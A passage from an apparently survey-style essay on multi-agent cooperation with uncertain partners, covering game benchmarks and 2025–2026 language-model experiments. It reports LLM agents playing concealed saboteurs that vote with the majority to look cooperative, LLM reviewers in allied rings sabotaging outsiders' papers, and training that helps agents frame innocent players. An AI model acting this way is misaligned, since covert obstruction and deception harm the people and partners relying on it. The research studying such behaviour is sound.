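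Their main experiment used six environments from five games, one of which was played from both sides. In each, they split 10 to 12 partner policies into two groups. An agent trained or planned with one group, then played with either the same group or the other. They compared reinforcement learning, several planners, and a combined method that used a learned policy to guide a planner's search. On average, the combined method did best when it knew the right group and had enough time to search.

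The driving game shows what planning can add. These results are for agents that knew the right group, with 20 seconds of search per move for the methods that plan:

| Method | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 93.12% | 4.14% | 2.74% |
| Planning with POTMMCP | 99.88% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Combined | 99.51% | 0.46% | 0.03% |

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the learning method crashed more often because it handled rare situations badly, whereas a planner can work out a response when such a situation arises. The best planner did slightly better than the combined method in this game, so combining planning and learning was not best in every game.

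With the wrong group, the combined method did worse than learning alone in four of the six environments, and planning alone was no better than learning in five. The planners inferred hidden facts partly from what they expected their partner to do, so a wrong model of the partner also gave them wrong beliefs about the state. More search could then lower performance, because it moved the agent away from its learned policy and towards the best choice under a false belief.

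The agent's beliefs also failed in the foraging game when its partner model was right. The game could start in about five million states that the agent could not tell apart, and the planner represented them with at most 2,320 guesses. The planner's performance fell as it searched longer.

Overall, the results were similar in cooperative, competitive and mixed games. But each game fixed which side the partner was on, as in the tests of BAPOSGMCP. The experiments therefore show how much a wrong model can hurt an agent's performance, but they don't test how well an agent can tell a friend from an enemy.

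### Melting Pot and mixed motives

Melting Pot has more than 50 game worlds and 250 test scenarios. Researchers can train agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the test partners during training. In some scenarios the trained agents are the majority, and in others they join a group of strangers. The main score is the average reward of the trained agents alone. In most worlds, an agent sees an 11-by-11-square area, mostly ahead of it.

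Its Coop Mining world resembles Join or Stay. One player can mine iron for a reward of 1, while gold needs exactly two players and gives each of them 8. Separate scenarios put the agent among partners that mine only gold, only iron, or both. In another, four partners mine only iron and one mines only gold, so the agent has to watch the others to find the willing partner. This tests whether the agent can detect a willing partner, but the unwilling partners don't gain when the agent fails.

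In Hidden Agenda, four crewmates collect gems while one impostor tries to freeze them, and the players vote on whom to remove. Agapiou and colleagues describe the impostor in one of the game's test scenarios as not particularly careful about being seen. Crewmates that succeed against it may still fail against one that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to freeze them.

Agapiou and colleagues also compared agents trained selfishly with agents trained to share their rewards. Sharing lowered scores overall, but in the river-cleaning game only agents that shared did significantly better than random. In Coins, another game, no trained agent learned to cooperate, but all had high normalised scores because the random agent that set the bottom of the scale did extremely badly.

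### Hidden-role games

Current hidden-role environments, many of them for language models, centre on a secret enemy. Win rate alone is a poor measure in these environments. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) calls it a high-variance signal and instead examines whole games of nine-player Werewolf. Even if games are independent, a win rate of 50 percent over 100 games has a margin of error of about 10 points.

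*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates working out the hidden roles from influencing others' votes. An agent may identify the traitor but still lose because it doesn't persuade the other players.

Researchers also measure detection in different ways:

- *CaM-Wolf* (2026) asks each agent for every other player's role after the second discussion. Its best agent got 32.6 percent right. A combined figure like this can mislead when most roles are the same. With one traitor among five players, calling everyone loyal is 80 percent accurate and detects nothing.
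- *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has a model read transcripts of Mafia games with two culprits, and records how often it names at least one and how often it names both. Two random guesses among ten players would include at least one culprit 38 percent of the time and both only 2 percent of the time.
- *QUACK* (2026) checks what players say against the game's own records, and found that 11.5 percent of accusations were strictly unsupported. This differs from false suspicion, because an unsupported accusation can be correct by luck and a well-supported one can be wrong.

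In these games, a partner is usually either fully on the agent's side or fully against it, so the games test whether an agent can find an enemy, but not whether it can tell a selfish partner from a mildly hostile one.

### A test of all three conditions

No published suite appears to vary visibility, uncertainty about a partner's type and reward linkage together.

| Suite | Visibility | Unknown partners | Reward linkage |
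|---|---|---|---|
| POSGGym | Adjustable in most games | Held-out styles of play | Set by each game |
| Melting Pot | Mostly fixed | Held-out partners, some with different aims | Varied in the training experiments |
| JaxAHT | Set by each game | Held-out styles of play | Fully shared reward |
| Hidden-role games | Set by the rules | Secret allies and enemies | Usually opposed teams |

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) offers another possible starting point. Its world, ALEM, gives agents separate observations and individual rewards. Researchers can make the tasks require more coordination without changing the world's underlying structure.

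Researchers could build the missing test from existing parts. They could start with a game that has individual rewards and adjustable visibility, then compute each agent's objective from a matrix of reward weights, as in RUSP. *CooT* already gives partners private reward functions, which a tester could reveal or hide. Baker's scripted cooperator and defector could serve as simple test partners, but a serious test would also need enemies trained against the finished agent, in games where the stakes rise enough to make waiting to defect worthwhile.

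## Language-model agents with a possible saboteur among them

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put language models in a position similar to Ana's. The models talk as well as act, and most play from written instructions instead of learning the game by practice. The experiments show that an agent can identify an enemy without knowing how to respond.

### A saboteur at the negotiating table

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) built a repeated negotiation game called TASMAN. In one scenario, a delivery company that wants a permit for small freight depots in Chicago has to agree terms with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The five parties must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible deals.

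Each party has private scores for the options and a private payoff that it receives if there is no deal. In each round, one party proposes a full deal, and the other four vote at the same time and give public reasons. A deal passes if four of the five parties accept it, including the proposer. After 15 failed rounds, the game ends without a deal. The same five parties play 20 games in a row.

The safety board is a saboteur with believable public priorities. It is privately told that it does best if the others never agree, and that its vote matters only when decisive, so at other times it can vote with the majority and look cooperative. When it rejects a deal, an honest party cannot tell whether it is obstructing or holding out for better terms. In every game, at least seven deals would satisfy all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the saboteur.

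Sarker and colleagues told some honest parties to be pragmatic and take any decent deal, and told others, the hard bargainers, to reject deals that barely beat their no-deal payoff unless they had good evidence that the other parties would offer no more. The main setting had two hard bargainers and two pragmatists, and a second had one hard bargainer and three pragmatists. Honest parties care only about their own scores, so their rewards are linked only because they need one another's votes.

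### Three ways of forming trust

The agents kept no transcript of earlier games. All they carried forward was a trust score between 0 and 1 for each partner, starting at 0.5. After each game, they updated it from the public record by one of three methods:

- In the *beta reputation system*, the agent counts acts of good and bad faith. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is good faith, and inventing a new objection once the old one has been met is bad faith. A program then sets trust to (g + 1)/(g + b + 2), where g and b are the accumulated good and bad evidence. A game with any evidence adds one unit in total, and older evidence fades by 10 percent per game.
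- With a *rubric*, the agent calculates five measures, such as how often a partner's vote helped to sink a deal that failed by one vote. It chooses how to weight them.
- In *free-form* assessment, the agent picks its own criteria.

The first method gives a partner a score of 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, after two games of purely good evidence and 0.26 after two games of purely bad evidence. The other two methods calculate the new score as 70 percent of the old one plus 30 percent of the latest assessment.

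The main results are for two models with step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. By the fifth game in the main setting, the saboteur had the lowest score in 82.5 to 100 percent of assessments, compared with 25 percent under random ranking. The table shows the average over all 20 games. The ranges include agents with and without instructions on how to use the scores.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
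|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 90–95% | 90–95% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Free-form | 98% | 75–89% |

No method was best for both models, but the beta reputation system was reliable for each. Detection rates also varied with the saboteur's model. Honest agents using free-form assessment detected a Gemini saboteur 97 to 99 percent of the time and a Grok saboteur 89 to 96 percent.

Ranking the saboteur last is easier than recognising it as an enemy. Grok agents with free-form scores and no instructions gave the saboteur an average of 0.62, more than the 0.5 they would give a stranger. They ranked it last only because they trusted everyone else more. Every group contained exactly one saboteur, so the experiment did not measure how often agents would turn against someone in a group without one.

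Agents could draw different conclusions about the saboteur from the same behaviour. With free-form assessment and instructions, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, and its pragmatists gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took its steady rejections as a sign of reliability, while pragmatists took them as unwillingness to cooperate. Each party always had the same role, so the difference may also come from the parties' identities.

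### Knowing the saboteur and failing to agree

The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a deal. A range covers the three methods of forming trust.

| What agents received | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one | Gemini, two | Gemini, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Their scores only | 41.0–46.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 43.0–48.5 |
| Their scores and instructions | 50.5–53.5 | 58.0–68.5 | 45.0–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
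| Instructions, all scores fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
| Instructions, random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

Trust scores alone did not significantly raise agreement for either model. The instructions told agents that an acceptable deal from trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get. The instructions also told agents to count votes and, if one party's vote was already lost, to satisfy all the others. With this advice, Grok's agreement rate in the second setting rose from 45.5 percent without trust scores to 68.5 percent with either beta reputation or free-form scores.

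The last two rows show whether the advice worked without real information about the partners. When every score was fixed at 0.5, agreement fell below the no-trust level in three of the four columns. Random scores, which differed between partners but revealed nothing about them, did not change agreement significantly. In Grok's best setting, however, agents with random scores reached 55.5 percent agreement, 10 points above the no-trust level. Free-form trust was another 13 points higher, a significant difference. Some of free-form trust's 23-point gain may therefore come from the advice itself, although the 10-point difference could also be chance.

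Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust–agreement gap*. It is the highest rate of agreement that a model could reach with its existing trust scores under any instructions, minus the rate it reaches now. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instructions that raise the rate give a lower bound on the gap. They therefore replayed the games and gave instructed agents the trust scores that uninstructed agents had formed. The table shows the results for Grok in the setting with one hard bargainer.

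| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with instructions | Gap is at least | Instructions from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points | 68.5% |

With beta reputation, 64.5 percent of games failed when agents had only reputation scores. The instructions would have prevented at least 47 percent of those failures (30.5 of the 64.5 points). Forming trust under the instructions from the start made no significant further difference. The agents already had enough information about their partners but needed help using it. In the main setting, with two hard bargainers, the gaps were 3.5 to 8 points and could have been due to chance.

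The 30.5-point bound for beta reputation looks large partly because agreement was lower with bare scores (35.5 percent) than with no scores (45.5 percent). About 10 of the 30.5 points only make up for that difference.

### The decisive vote

Most failed games were near misses. Typically, an honest party proposed a deal that suited all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur. Two rejections block a deal, so once the saboteur rejected one, any other voter could block it. The agents who cast the second rejection recognised this in only 0.8 percent of cases. Some instead rejected a deal because they expected the saboteur to block it anyway.

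Suppose a hard bargainer is offered a deal worth 77 to it, ending without a deal is worth 67, and it hopes for a later deal worth 92. Holding out is worthwhile only if the probability p of getting the better deal is at least 40 percent, since 92p + 67(1 − p) must be at least 77. Correctly identifying the saboteur should lower the bargainer's estimate of p, because all the other parties then have to be satisfied at once. If it keeps its old estimate, it gains nothing from knowing who the saboteur is.

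Grok made this connection more often when given instructions. Among its hard bargainers that settled, the share who argued that the saboteur would keep blocking deals rose from 35 to 62 percent. Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well when it chose its own criteria, but it ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74 to 94 percent of its deciding rejections, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok. Gemini sometimes wrote in its private notes that a hard bargainer had to reject the deal. Sarker and colleagues wrote that role, so some of the deadlock may come from Gemini following one instruction more closely than another.

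Gemini still gained 16 points in one condition, from 36.5 percent without trust to 52.5 percent with free-form scores and instructions, but the scores alone had brought it to 48.5 percent. The lack of a measurable gap for Gemini shows only that these instructions did not help it, and different ones might.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a related failure in a game where group members contribute to avoid a shared loss. Scripted partners played so that every contribution was wasted, but no model settled on contributing nothing. Two models kept contributing after the outcome was decided. This is like Ana continuing to join when she has every reason to expect Ben to stay.

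Not all language models show this gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, also using step-by-step reasoning, reached a deal in about 95 percent of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. Without such reasoning, Grok and GPT-5.4 Mini often accepted deals worth less to them than no deal, so their agreement rates mean little. All four models are fast, cheap versions, and stronger ones such as Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since appeared.

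The saboteur also had no reason to wait, since every game was worth about the same. Sarker and colleagues leave adaptive saboteurs and groups with more than one saboteur to future work.

### Corruption without ill will

A group can also fail because its members' actions go wrong, even when nobody wants it to fail. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that is in effect Join or Stay with more players and the same payoffs. Choosing Stag is like joining, and choosing Hare is like staying. In the main version, three of five players had to choose Stag for the hunt to succeed.

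The players spoke in a fixed order, and each saw the reports of those before it. Some players were "corrupted", meaning that after they chose, the simulator switched Stag to Hare or Hare to Stag in both the public record and the action that counted. The same model then wrote a new justification to fit the switched choice. Players did not know this was happening, although their instructions asked them to consider whether they trusted the others' reports.

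Liu and colleagues kept the original choices, so they could calculate how often the group would have succeeded if the simulator had carried out those choices. The last row of the table is a hypothetical comparison in which every agent chooses Stag 90 percent of the time, independently of the other agents and of what it sees.

| | One of five corrupted | Four of five corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Success by original choices | 97% | 78% |
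| Success after switching | 97% | 12% |
| Success after switching, if all choose Stag 90% of the time | 95% | 5% |

Most of the fall from 97 to 12 percent comes directly from the simulator switching agents' choices. If all five agents choose Stag and the simulator switches two, three remain and the group succeeds. If it switches three or more, the group fails however willing its members are. The group can therefore tolerate switches to at most 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent, of its choices. The hypothetical agents never react to anything and would succeed 99 percent of the time by their original choices, but their success rate still falls sharply after the switches.

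The real groups did slightly better than the hypothetical one under heavy corruption, possibly because some corrupted agents chose Hare. The simulator turned those choices into Stag, so the agents' caution could accidentally help the group.

The decline from 97 to 78 percent reflects the agents' own choices. Agents were more likely to choose Stag when earlier reports showed more of it, and about 50 percentage points more likely when all the reports showed Stag than when none did. But the five-player games had no matching condition without corruption, and they lasted at most four rounds. The 78 percent is also not the rate an uncorrupted group would reach, because agents had already seen switched reports when they made many of these choices.

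With four of the five agents corrupted, honest agents earned an average of 1.44 per turn, less than the 2 they could have earned by always choosing Hare. They would have earned 3.03 if the simulator had carried out everyone's choices. They were instructed to help the group reach the best outcome, so they may have accepted more risk than agents told to maximise their own payoff.

Liu and colleagues avoid the word "adversarial" because the corrupted agents were not trying to harm anyone. Li and colleagues' model of hidden traitors also replaces agents' actions, but an adversary chooses the replacements to do the most damage. A corrupted agent in Liu and colleagues' paper is more like Ben if he worked on the bid every week but a faulty system lost his files. Ana would be right to expect nothing from him next week, but he would need technical help, and punishing him would achieve nothing. The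 invented justification makes the two cases harder to tell apart because it presents a technical fault as a deliberate choice.

The experiment cannot show how much damage false reports do alone, because the switch changed the report and the action together. Liu and colleagues suggest a further test with false reports but faithfully executed actions. They used groups of identical agents from seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, ERNIE 5.0, GLM-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Several of these now have newer versions, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

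No model in either experiment decided for itself to become hostile. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) gave models that choice in a simulation of scientific peer review. Fifty agents submitted and reviewed papers, and reviewers could sabotage a rival's paper. Ten of the agents belonged to two rings of five allies. In two versions of the simulation, ring members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sabotaged outsiders at 75 and 80 percent of their opportunities, compared with 12 and 20 percent for reviewers who belonged to no ring. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the rates were 30 and 32 percent for ring members and 13 and 11 percent for the other reviewers. An agent's hostility can therefore depend on whether its partner belongs to the same group, and a good record with its allies may be weak evidence of how it will treat a stranger.

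### Rewarding agents for reading and persuading

The agents in these experiments relied on their instructions. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* tests whether further training can teach language models to find a traitor and get others to act on what they find. It applies reinforcement learning to small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek and Llama families.

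Training agents with a reward only for winning worked badly. In Werewolf, where villagers vote to expel hidden wolves, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. A win depends on many messages and votes by several players, so it is hard to tell from the result which ones helped. The exception was Avalon's Assassin, the traitor who tries to name Merlin at the end. Its reward depends largely on one judgement, and an agent trained only in that role improved steadily.

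The researchers then rewarded two skills separately. For *social reading*, the agent states which side it thinks each player is on, and the simulator compares this with the true roles. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent in Avalon and from 46 to 65 percent in Werewolf. In Werewolf, it improved most on later days, when it had more discussion and votes to draw on.

For *social influence*, an agent earns reward when other players vote the way it intended. In one test, the agent played a wolf's ally and tried to direct votes towards an innocent player of its choice. Training raised the success rate by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B but by only 2 for Qwen3-4B. Influence over team approvals in Avalon improved more consistently, by 11 to 21 points across five models. The same training can thus help an agent expose a traitor or, if it is the traitor, frame a loyal player.

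Influence is most useful when an agent knows whom to accuse, because a persuasive agent with a wrong suspicion can lead the whole group to the wrong person. Before any training, asking Qwen3-4B to plan how it would influence others lowered its side's win rate in Werewolf from 21 to 12 percent. Asking it instead to write down its beliefs about the hidden roles raised the rate to 30 percent, and asking for both raised it to 34 percent.

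For full games, the researchers combined the two skills in one reward:

R = λ₁ · reading + λ₂ · influence + λ₃ · events − λ₄ · format errors − λ₅ · leaks

The λs are weights, "events" are useful steps such as expelling a wolf, and "leaks" are public disclosures of information that the rules require a player to keep private. One trained model controlled every player on a side. Its win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 in six-player Werewolf, from 10 percent to at least 95 in the nine-player version, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 percent in Avalon. The reward did not include winning but was closely related to it, because expelling wolves is most of what villagers must do to win. Unlike the exact solutions of Avalon, these figures depend on how well the opponents played.

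The trained villagers also beat wolves controlled by nine other models, playing 100 games against each. They won 96 percent of games against Qwen3-4B, 94 percent against the larger Qwen3.7-Max and 72 percent against Kimi K2.5, the hardest opponent. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, might be harder still. The comparison doesn't include the untrained villagers' win rates against the same opponents, so it shows that the trained team is strong but not how much training improved it.

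All the villagers in this test were copies of one model, and a different model usually wrote the wolves' messages. The villagers may have learned to identify one another by writing style, which would not help an agent that joins a group of strangers. The wolves were also fixed models that had not trained against the villagers, so the test does not measure how a traitor could learn to exploit them.

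In a blinded comparison of complete games, raters gave the trained villagers an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall quality and the untrained ones 1.43. Training improved the villagers' strategy more than the naturalness of their conversation. The paper describes the raters as human, but it also checks for overlap between the evaluator and one of the opponent models, which suggests that a language model supplied some of the ratings.

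### How friendly partners fail

Language models can fail to coordinate even when there is no saboteur and no reason to suspect one. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move to the goal in a conversation of at most 50 turns. They could describe the maze however they liked, and a third model worked out which route they had agreed on.

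For comparison, Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent the complete map or both half-maps. About half the models solved the mazes almost perfectly with the complete map, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Almost all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The copies had the same ability and the same goal, so the extra loss came from having to work together.

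In one game, a Grok 3 agent gave positions as row and column without saying so, and its partner read them as column and row. Neither agent immediately noticed the mismatch because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in both systems. The most successful models tended to avoid such problems from the beginning. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, describing what it could see and asking for the information it lacked. GPT-4.1 mini could also solve the mazes alone, but it opened by explaining the map's symbols without defining a coordinate system.

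The opening message had lasting effects. On a scale where 1 means the agents reached the goal, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 together when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the first message before the weaker model took over. This greatly improved the weaker model's results, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the route. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

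Pairs of different models could have further problems. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, and agents running on the same model had fewer disagreements. The strongest models in the study included o3 and GPT-5, and companies have released several generations of models since then, so the size of the gap in 2025 is a poor guide to its size now.

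A group cannot blame a saboteur for its failures until it knows how often it would fail without one. TASMAN has no such comparison, because all its groups contained a saboteur. Its beta reputation system also counts an important factual claim as evidence of bad faith if the record contradicts it. Under that rule, the two Grok 3 agents in the maze could have lost trust in each other, although both were trying to reach the same goal.
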